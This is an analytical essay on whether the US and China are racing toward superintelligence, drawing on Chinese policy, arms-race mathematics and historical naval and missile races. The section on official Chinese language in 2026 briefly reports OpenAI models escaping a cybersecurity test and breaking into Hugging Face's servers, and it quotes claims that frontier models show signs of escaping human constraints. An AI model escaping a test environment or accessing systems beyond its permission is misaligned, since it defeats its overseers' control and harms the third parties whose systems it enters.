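It is hard to tell whether China spends less because it has other aims or because it can't get the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a bet on computing power alone would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the chip shortage is the main reason, their lower spending today is weak evidence of what they would do with more chips.

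Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 suggests that a shortage of chips is only part of the explanation. After Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing made companies ask for approval to buy it. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have taken the chips. Beijing seems to care more about having its own suppliers, which would help in a contest lasting decades but would slow China down in a short one.

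### Secrecy and safety

The leading Chinese laboratories release much of their work publicly. Zhou lists three open-weight models from the summer of 2026: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Graylin notes that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed technical papers as well. A state that hoped to gain a decisive strategic advantage from these models would be very unlikely to let companies post them on the internet.

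But a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing, and open models attract users. We would learn more from seeing whether a Chinese laboratory kept publishing its best work after taking the lead. There are also some signs that China is guarding its know-how. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

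Clear cases of Beijing waiving a safety rule to get ahead of the Americans are hard to find. Graylin describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and says the government reviews models before public release. This is some evidence against racing, but reviewers could check a chatbot's political answers without testing whether anyone can control it. Zhipu's plan makes safety one of four priorities, but another is full self-training, which could make AI much harder to oversee.

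### How official language on risk changed in 2026

In 2026, Chinese state and party publications became much more direct about the danger of losing control of AI. In January, *People's Daily* printed *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between Peng, one of its commentators, and Zeng, a researcher who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Peng said that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor. Zeng replied that it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to lead humanity into a disaster it could not recover from. He also doubted that training on human feedback, the usual way to make AI behave, would work on superintelligence.

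In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should be more aware of the risks and keep AI safe and controllable. That month OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong (2026) responded in *Who Will Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. He wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but also quoted a sceptic. He blamed the incident on America's lack of attention to safety and ruled out refusing to develop AI.

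The strongest warning came on November 16 in *Qiushi* itself. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and it might even threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so it was probably not one editor's slip.

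The biggest change was in who made the claim. In January *People's Daily* attributed the warning to an outside expert, and in July Zhong mostly reported what others thought. In November the party's journal stated the danger as a fact about current models.

It is less clear that policy changed. Thibodeau points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Qing mentions human survival in one sentence of a long essay and doesn't call for slower development. Much of the rest is about poorer countries' access to AI and the harm done by unnamed countries that impose export controls. Qing wants cooperation to begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, which would do little to restrain a laboratory trying to automate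 its own research.

The new language could also fit with racing. A government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone has a strong reason to avoid it, but if it also thinks an intelligence explosion is possible, it has accepted the premise that makes people race. Amodei holds both beliefs and concludes that democracies must slow down and stay ahead of China.

### How close are Chinese models?

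The most useful estimates measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in time. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber capabilities was six or seven months. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, but doesn't explain how it was measured. He adds that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Price is part of the reason, as he says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals.

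Rankings can make the gap look even smaller. Zhou reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models tested by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He also reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that a model from GLM-5.3's developer was half a year behind in the same field. The broader estimate deserves more weight because a model can score well on a single test that happens to suit it.

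Comparisons of released models also leave out models that laboratories have not released. One of the OpenAI models in the July break-in was more capable than anything the company had released. The true American lead may therefore be longer than the lead in released models, for which half a year is a reasonable guess.

A small gap between Chinese and American models shows that Chinese companies could take part in a race, but not that they are racing the United States. Companies that compete for customers at home would also try to keep up with the best models abroad. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower knows which approaches have worked.

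### Military uses and hidden programmes

Armies have good reasons to want AI whether or not superintelligence is possible. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian, Israeli and American armed forces already use it to find targets, and China's presumably want to do the same. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) cites Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan and an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran with Anthropic's Claude Code.

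These examples are strong evidence of military rivalry but weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. Much military work doesn't need the newest model. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model, because the armed forces take so long to certify software.

China could have a secret superintelligence programme. Published American plans did not mention the Manhattan Project, and Chinese leaders who wanted a similar programme would have no reason to announce it in a Five-Year Plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The lack of any mention of superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative is therefore only moderate evidence that China isn't racing towards it.

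China could hide the goal of building superintelligence more easily than the computing power needed to pursue it. If Chinese companies own 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, a secret project on the scale of the leading American laboratories would probably take a large share of the country's best chips, and the commercial laboratories would notice the shortage. This argument weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

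### Do intentions matter?

A common reply is that countries have to plan for their rivals' capabilities rather than their current intentions, because leaders can change their minds in a week, while rebuilding neglected defences may take years. On this view, the United States should prepare for Xi to become interested in superintelligence, even if he has no interest in it today. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that this could happen quickly, because Chinese laboratories are probably well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

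How long China's present intentions remain a useful guide depends on how quickly it could switch to racing. Within weeks, Beijing could tell its laboratories to merge their research teams and stop publishing. Catching up in computing power would take much longer, since by Kahl's figures China is behind by at least seven to one. If that took three years, other governments would see much of it happening and have time to respond, so China's present intentions would be a useful guide for a year or two. If a better algorithm let China race with the chips it already has, other governments might have only a few months' warning.

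Capabilities are also a less reliable basis for planning than the reply assumes. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what AI can do are often badly wrong. A planner who ignores intentions and can't measure capabilities will tend to prepare for the worst case. Chinese planners who followed the same rule would have to ignore every American assurance and prepare for a country with most of the world's AI computing power and a declared aim of global dominance.

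Dodge and Hochberg avoid some of these problems because their case depends on what China wants. They think its intentions are clear and hostile, and that the United States can limit only China's capabilities, by denying it chips, tools and expertise.

### Different tracks or rival world orders?

Kahl thinks the United States and China are competing in several fields at once rather than in a single race. The fields are the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the global spread of technology and standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced AI services while China gains ground with cheaper models and AI in factories, a result he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly describes Chinese developers as racing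 on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. China already accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Graylin.

Other writers still see the United States and China as being in one contest. Späth argues that most countries can do well without building frontier models, but that for these two AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg trace the contest to politics, arguing that American and Chinese goals for the world order are "fundamentally at odds" and that each country wants AI as a means to shape that order.

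They may be right about the conflict even if Kahl is right about the tracks. A country can try to change the world order by selling cheap models to a hundred governments and filling its factories with robots. That would be a serious contest for power, and the United States could lose it without either side building superintelligence.

Dodge and Hochberg also say China favours arms control for AI because it is behind, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. If so, Beijing should have welcomed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. Instead, its commerce ministry attacked the plan, and Qing did not ask for a slowdown in November. The refusal doesn't refute the theory, because Amodei had tied his offer to tighter chip controls, but Beijing has not taken up the idea of slowing the Americans down.

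Xiao accepts in *Beyond the AI Race* that the two countries will compete, and proposes that they handle shared risks separately from that competition, starting with exchanges on safety tests and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Dodge and Hochberg would expect China to cheat, but such small steps would at least limit what either side could lose from cheating.

Kahl's argument is weakest if superintelligence becomes possible. The tracks he describes are separate only as long as a lead in models doesn't also bring a lead in chips, robots and weapons. An AI far more capable than any human might design all three, though someone would still have to build the factories. If Chinese leaders came to expect such a system soon, their current preference for useful, widely used AI would be a poor guide to what they would do next.

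## Does one state's build-up make its rival build more?

States often respond to a rival's build-up with their own, but the escalation seldom continues without limit. Before 1914 Britain answered German battleships with a larger number of its own, until Germany could no longer afford to compete. In the 1960s the United States built a thousand long-range missiles, partly because it feared a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. But studies of military budgets tend to find that domestic politics and routine explain at least as much of the spending as the rival's build-up does.

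None of these cases involved software or private laboratories, but historians know how the cases ended and have read many of the secret papers about them. Nobody outside government can yet read the equivalent papers on AI.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposite theories in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a student handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares them. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to back down. This frightens or angers the rival and makes it readier to fight. The first state decides it was too gentle and threatens more. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

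In the deterrence model, the mistake is to be too soft. A state makes a concession to calm its rival, and the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally sets a limit, the rival doesn't believe it. Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and a year later he apparently didn't expect them to fight for Poland.

Cancelling a missile may calm the rival if the spiral model fits, but it may invite aggression if the deterrence model fits. According to the handout, firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, or when it makes demands that it knows are illegitimate. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, because it will think its threats won them, and when they would make it better able to take the rest of what it wants. Threats and concessions both work in some disputes and both fail in others.

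The handout explains spirals mainly by misjudgement, such as leaders underrating how aggressive they look or wrongly expecting other countries to give in to threats. But a spiral can also begin between governments that judge each other correctly. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Leaders can't bind their successors, as Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), so even a government that trusts its rival today has some reason to arm against whoever governs there next.

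It is hard to tell from outside which model fits a given rivalry. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, writes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that scholars need the archives to tell which.

### Richardson's equations

Neither model shows how far a build-up will go. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself through positive feedback, but positive feedback can fade as well as explode. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, worked out when each happens. He began putting the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. His model has two equations, one for each country:

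dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, such as their yearly military spending.
- dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
- k is how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and l is how strongly the second reacts to the first's.
- a and b are fatigue, or how much the burden of a country's own arms holds it back.
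- g and h are grievance, the pressure to arm that would remain even if neither side had any weapons. For a contented country, this number is negative.

Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these together gives the levels at which the race could settle:

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

To find out whether the race really does settle there, suppose something pushes the countries a little way off. Let X and Y be their distances from x₀ and y₀. The grievance terms cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. The solutions combine terms of the form e^(λt), and Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives the equation that λ must satisfy:

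λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

This has two real roots, which add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. Their sum is negative, so at least one root is negative. If ab > kl, their product is positive, so both are negative and the disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one root is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially. The race is therefore stable when the product of the two countries' fatigue coefficients (ab) exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients (kl).

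If two identical countries have a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l, the level at which each settles simplifies to 10/(1 − k). With no reaction (k = 0), each country stops at 10. With k = 0.5, the rival's 10 adds 5 to each country's level, the rival's extra 5 adds 2.5, and so on, until each reaches 20. With k = 0.9, each round is a tenth smaller than the last, and each country reaches 100. With k = 1.1, each round is larger than the last, so the build-up has no limit. The table shows what happens if both countries start from zero, with time measured in years.

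| Reaction (k) | Settled level | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 18 | 39 | 95 |
| 1.1 | none | 22 | 65 | 1,909 |

Two countries can therefore react to each other's build-ups without starting a runaway race. At k = 0.9 the race eventually stops, though it is self-reinforcing and very wasteful, since each country ends up with ten times the arms it would have wanted alone. This would be hard to tell at the time, because after two years the race that will stop has reached 18, compared with 22 for the one that won't.

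Even two contented countries, with negative g and h, can race without limit if ab < kl and something pushes their arms past a certain level. Richardson thought much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

The result also depends on what the countries react to. In the equations above, each reacts to the rival's total arms. If each reacts only to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, any fatigue makes the race settle (Florida State University). Delay makes the race less stable. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that when reactions lag by more than a critical time, a race that would have settled can instead cycle through build-up, exhaustion and renewed fear.

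Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The amount above £195 million roughly doubled every year, as it would in a runaway race. The fit gave a value for k − a of about 0.73, well above zero, the point past which the model is unstable.

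But the fit rests on four data points, and Smith notes that internal processes, such as the influence of a military-industrial complex, could produce the same exponential growth. A shared reaction to a third country could do so too. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, also objects that the states in Richardson's model make no choices. The game-theoretic models used for AI do let states choose.

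### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, expected that a fleet with a real chance against Britain's in the North Sea would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

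Britain took several years to react to Germany's naval build-up. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, counts 39 British battleships finished or under construction in 1904, 15 more than Germany and as many as France and Russia combined. Britain planned mainly against France and Russia until after 1906. By then Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet in the war of 1904 and 1905, and between 1904 and 1907 Britain settled its disputes with both countries. Meanwhile, Germany passed new navy laws in 1906 and 1908, and the second raised its construction to four large ships a year.

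In 1909 British politicians and newspapers feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. The government had been divided between four new ships and six, but it ordered eight. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts (the new type of battleship) than Germany's existing law provided for, and would start two ships for every one that Germany added, which was close to stating a value for k.

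Germany couldn't keep up. Britain had raised new taxes in 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis, while the empire's politics made it hard for the German government to find new revenue. A growing number of German critics said Britain was richer and the army should come first. German naval construction slowed from 1912, although a new law that year added a few ships to the plan. Germany's total defence budget still jumped from £68 million in 1912 to £95 million in 1913, mostly because of a huge expansion of the army. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

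In Richardson's terms, Britain had a high k (a strong reaction to its rival's arms) and low fatigue, while Germany had high fatigue. Whether the race ran away depended on the product of the two countries' reactions, so once Germany stopped responding, no British response, however strong, could cause a runaway race. But the money Germany didn't spend on its navy helped fund its army, which contributed to an arms race on land.

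Negotiation had little to do with the slowdown. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a future war, while Britain wanted fewer German ships. Tirpitz could block any deal he disliked. Churchill then proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building that he hoped would stop the cycle of action and reaction. The International Churchill Society (2015) recounts that Germany's rulers opposed it, as did many people in Britain, including members of the government.

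The spiral and deterrence models each explain part of this. Tirpitz's threat backfired, as the spiral model predicts. But Germany wanted to change the world order, not merely to feel safe, and British firmness won the naval race. Both points fit the deterrence model better. Jervis calls the British complaint "half correct". Germany did aim its fleet at Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy could already seize German colonies and trade.

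Historians disagree about how much the naval race mattered. Many who study the Royal Navy now play it down, because Britain built ships to defend its whole empire. Brose argues that the race helped to draw Britain into the war in 1914. According to 1914-1918-Online, the race did not cause the decision for war, but it created mutual distrust that left less room for diplomacy. That seems the safer judgement, because the race had been more or less over for two years when war broke out.

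### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned another round of battleship building but negotiated an end to it. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships each country should scrap, including 30 of America's. The treaty of February 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years.

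Several things made this possible. All three governments were short of money or facing legislatures that didn't want to spend it at the same time. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so cheating would have been slow and visible. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their western Pacific bases.

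The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is strong evidence that governments can stop a naval race by agreement. But the signatories soon turned to building large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit until another treaty restricted them in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, which allowed Japan fewer capital ships than Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The agreement had lowered arms for more than a decade without removing the grievance, and Richardson's equations imply that arms will rise again from any level, even zero, while grievance remains.

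### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence analysts soon estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

The United States turned out to have more launchers than the Soviet Union. By September 1961, analysts had used photographs from the new Corona spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. Soviet leaders had encouraged the earlier overestimate by boasting about their missiles.

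Kennedy's government went on building anyway. It settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, so the United States had to plan for the worst. He said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He argued that nuclear build-ups "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side".

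McNamara's account leaves out Congress. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that McNamara had privately agreed with White House advisers who thought about 450 Minutemen would be enough, but asked for 950 because he thought Congress would not forgive a smaller request. If this is right, the supposed Soviet missiles affected the total mainly through American politics, and the political pressure continued after the evidence for those missiles had fallen away.

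The Soviet Union reacted to the American build-up by putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, though fear may not have been its only motive. Jervis considers the possibility that each side only wanted to hold the other in check, and that American misjudgement of the Soviet missile programme made things worse. But he also cites newer research suggesting that Khrushchev wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on West Berlin. Even that pressure may have been defensive, because Khrushchev was worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany and the survival of East Germany.

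The United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, at 1,054. The Soviet Union overtook it a few years later and continued to about 1,600. The Soviet government may have been following its own plan regardless of what the Americans did. Or it may have been reacting late to the American build-up of the early 1960s, in which case the Americans would have had to stop much earlier to make a difference.

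### Wohlstetter's challenge and the statistical studies

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, attacked the action–reaction account in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. In its usual version, American officials exaggerated Soviet plans and built too much, which made the Soviet Union build more. Wohlstetter compared about 50 official forecasts of Soviet forces, made from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts were usually too low, and in most cases even the top of the forecast range was too low.

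He also found that American spending on strategic nuclear forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen far since the 1950s, and that the arsenal's total explosive power had shrunk. He concluded that the two countries were rivals, but that the fall in American spending ruled out a spiral.

Wohlstetter's evidence is good against a general law that governments overestimate their rivals and then overbuild, but weaker against the idea that they react at all. The forecasts he examined start just after the missile gap, the largest overestimate of the period, and his measures of spending and explosive power don't capture improvements in quality. The United States began developing missiles with several warheads partly to overwhelm defences that it expected the Soviet Union to build, so reaction may explain why that programme began. Reaction doesn't explain why the United States went on fitting the extra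 warheads after a 1972 treaty limited those defences to almost nothing.

Statisticians have tested this by estimating Richardson's equations from military budgets. Nazli Choucri and Robert North studied the great powers from 1870 to 1914 and found that domestic growth and the previous year's budget explained military spending at least as well as rivals' budgets did. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found little sign of a Richardson race in American, Soviet and Chinese spending during the Cold War. Smith, who has surveyed this literature with Paul Dunne, reports limited evidence of stable equations linking any two rivals. India and Pakistan came closest, with budgets that showed a fairly steady pattern of reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons.

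The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action–reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". In his view, each country's armament policy follows its own imperatives. The statistics don't support so strong a verdict. Last year's military budget is usually the best predictor of this year's, but that would also be true if a government were adjusting slowly to its rival. Results also depend on the researcher's choice of exchange rate and equation, and Smith warns that researchers can keep trying specifications until one confirms what they already believed.

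These studies can also miss reactions that cross from one kind of weapon to another. Jervis writes that the Soviet build-up of tanks and troops in Europe pushed the United States towards larger and more varied nuclear forces. A study that compared only the two sides' missiles would have missed that reaction.

Domestic and foreign causes are also less separate than they appear in the statistics. Jervis thinks that after the mid-1960s both superpowers' leaders armed out of fear of inferiority, and that the political influence of their armed forces reinforced this fear. A minister who builds more because legislators would punish him for falling behind is responding to both domestic politics and the rival. Overall, the evidence indicates that states respond moderately to a rival's build-up, though how much varies greatly with who is in power and what they can afford.

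### What carries over to AI

The fear of coming second is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. Jervis argues that states react more strongly when they think a rival's lead could destroy them. When Americans debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain". A government that expects AI to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage has a high k for the same reason. If a government thinks it can make up a six-month lag, it can wait and see.

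In 1961 a few rolls of satellite film corrected a large error in American estimates of Soviet missiles, but no satellite can photograph what an unreleased AI model can do. The inputs to AI are easier to count. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026) classes the American–Chinese contest mainly as a "latent" arms race, one over enabling resources such as chips, computing power and skilled people. Satellites can photograph large data centres and power stations, and chip factories keep sales records. A rival could use these to estimate a country's computing power, but a better algorithm could make that estimate a badly misleading guide to what the country's AI can do, leaving planners as poorly informed about their rival as McNamara was in 1961.

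The Washington treaty also suggests that governments would find it easier to limit chips than algorithms, and that a limit on chips would lead companies to put more effort into algorithms, much as the treaty's limits on battleships led navies to build more cruisers.

Software, unlike a battleship, can be copied. When one country's laboratory publishes a method or releases a model, developers in the other country can improve without spending much or deciding to race. The two countries' capabilities then rise together, and this copying can be mistaken for a reaction to the rival's build-up. Copying could also weaken real reactions, because states have less reason to work for a lead that lasts only months. But a government that fears theft may classify its research, and its rival may then overestimate how far that research has advanced.

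Private companies do most of the building, and CEPA notes that profit drives both innovation and production in AI. Much of the pressure to build is therefore closer to Richardson's g (pressure that exists whatever the rival does) than to his k (the reaction to the rival's build-up), since American companies would be racing each other for customers even if China had no AI. Evidence that governments are reacting to each other would have to come from particular decisions, such as an export rule or a public investment.

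Fatigue may be weaker too. Dreadnoughts earned Germany no money, while a data centre can earn money that pays for the next one. Investors still have limits. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers forecasts that the largest technology companies will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on AI over five years. He calculates that the higher figure would need about $2.7 trillion of revenue a year to give a normal return. If the revenue doesn't come, the money may run out faster than it did for the German navy, because investors can withdraw quickly. A government afraid of falling behind could then fund the build-up itself.

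Low fatigue matters most if both countries insist on being ahead. As Jervis says of armies, if each side feels safe only with the larger army, no level of arms can satisfy both. Suppose two identical countries each try to stay 10 units ahead and react to any shortfall with a strength of 1. With fatigue of 1, each levels off at 10 units. With fatigue of 0.1, each levels off at 100, and with no fatigue they never stop building.

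## If a rival may race, does it pay to race?

In most models, a state that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too. When the rival only might race, the answer depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, how much speed a state gains by cutting safety, and whether its own racing makes the rival more likely to race. Nobody has measured any of these, so the models can show which beliefs would justify racing, but not whether those beliefs are true.

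### The case for racing

The best-known arguments for racing come from two 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Aschenbrenner expected the owners of superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over everyone else. Amodei proposed that an "entente" of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority". If a lead in AI would bring that much power, a government can hardly let a hostile rival have it.

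It also matters who wins. A dictatorship with such a lead could dominate other countries and might never fall, because superintelligence would be so useful for coercing and manipulating people. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but accept that this fear is reasonable.

Advocates argue that a large lead would make racing less dangerous. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead brings "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead" to get safety right. A country a year ahead could stop for eight months at the critical moment and still finish first, while a country level with its rival couldn't safely stop for a week. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

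Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other reasons advocates give for racing. Alignment researchers may need the most capable systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. Delay also postpones cures and economic growth. Kreps argues that speed helps to keep the peace in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

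A government can believe that AI might kill everyone and still find the case for racing convincing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes racing, gives an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A Chinese superintelligence would end in either lost control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20.

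Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims: that AI could in principle give a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country could get it soon enough, and that trying would still be its best option once rivals had reacted. Mateusz casts most doubt on the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted, and China is much stronger than any of them. These wars are imperfect analogies, because the United States could have fought on at a higher cost and AI might lower that cost. But if neither side can gain a decisive advantage, a race could just leave both with more dangerous weapons.

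Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead to work on safety also needs a lot to go right. Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American president would also have to be willing to give up some of the lead for safety, and Trump's response to Amodei in September 2026 suggests that a president might prefer to keep it.

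### How much safety do racers give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Its rules are:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed.
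- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it would take almost any risk to win. With no precautions at all, it would score 0.5. The leader's score must not fall below that, so its safety level can be at most 0.3, which is exactly its lead. A lower level would only add risk, so the leader chooses 0.3 and wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

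To get the overall risk, we need the average lead. When two numbers are drawn at random from between 0 and 1, small gaps are more common than large ones, and a gap of Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ). The average is:

∫₀¹ Δ · 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

The average safety level is therefore 1/3, and the probability of disaster is 2/3. The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for this case, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same answer. Their formulas also give the probability of disaster in other situations:

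| Situation | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity, double the range of capability | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams raise the risk here because the top two of five teams, with an average gap of 1/6, tend to be closer together than two teams on their own. Enmity raises it because a runner-up that hates the leader will take bigger risks to win. With half the enmity, the runner-up would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly, so the leader can maintain a safety level of twice its lead. A wider range of capability makes skill matter more and corner-cutting matter less.

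More information can make teams less safe. Suppose two teams with full enmity know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, which is worth εs to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = 1/2, so each team chooses that level. Once the teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety falls to the size of its lead, which is usually less than 1/2. With half the enmity, however, two teams that know both capabilities are safer than two that each know only their own.

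The model supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a leader with a longer lead is safer. It also gives the same rule as Amodei's 2026 plan, under which democracies would slow down by no more than the length of their lead. But a long lead is reassuring only if one side has it, and when both race, neither can count on getting one. The leader uses whatever lead it has to improve safety and accepts the remaining risk.

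These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety slows a team down one for one and that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster. The figure of 2/3 also assumes full enmity, meaning that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Many people who worry about human extinction would reject that assumption first, and with less enmity the model gives a lower risk. The model doesn't cover teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

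### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken?

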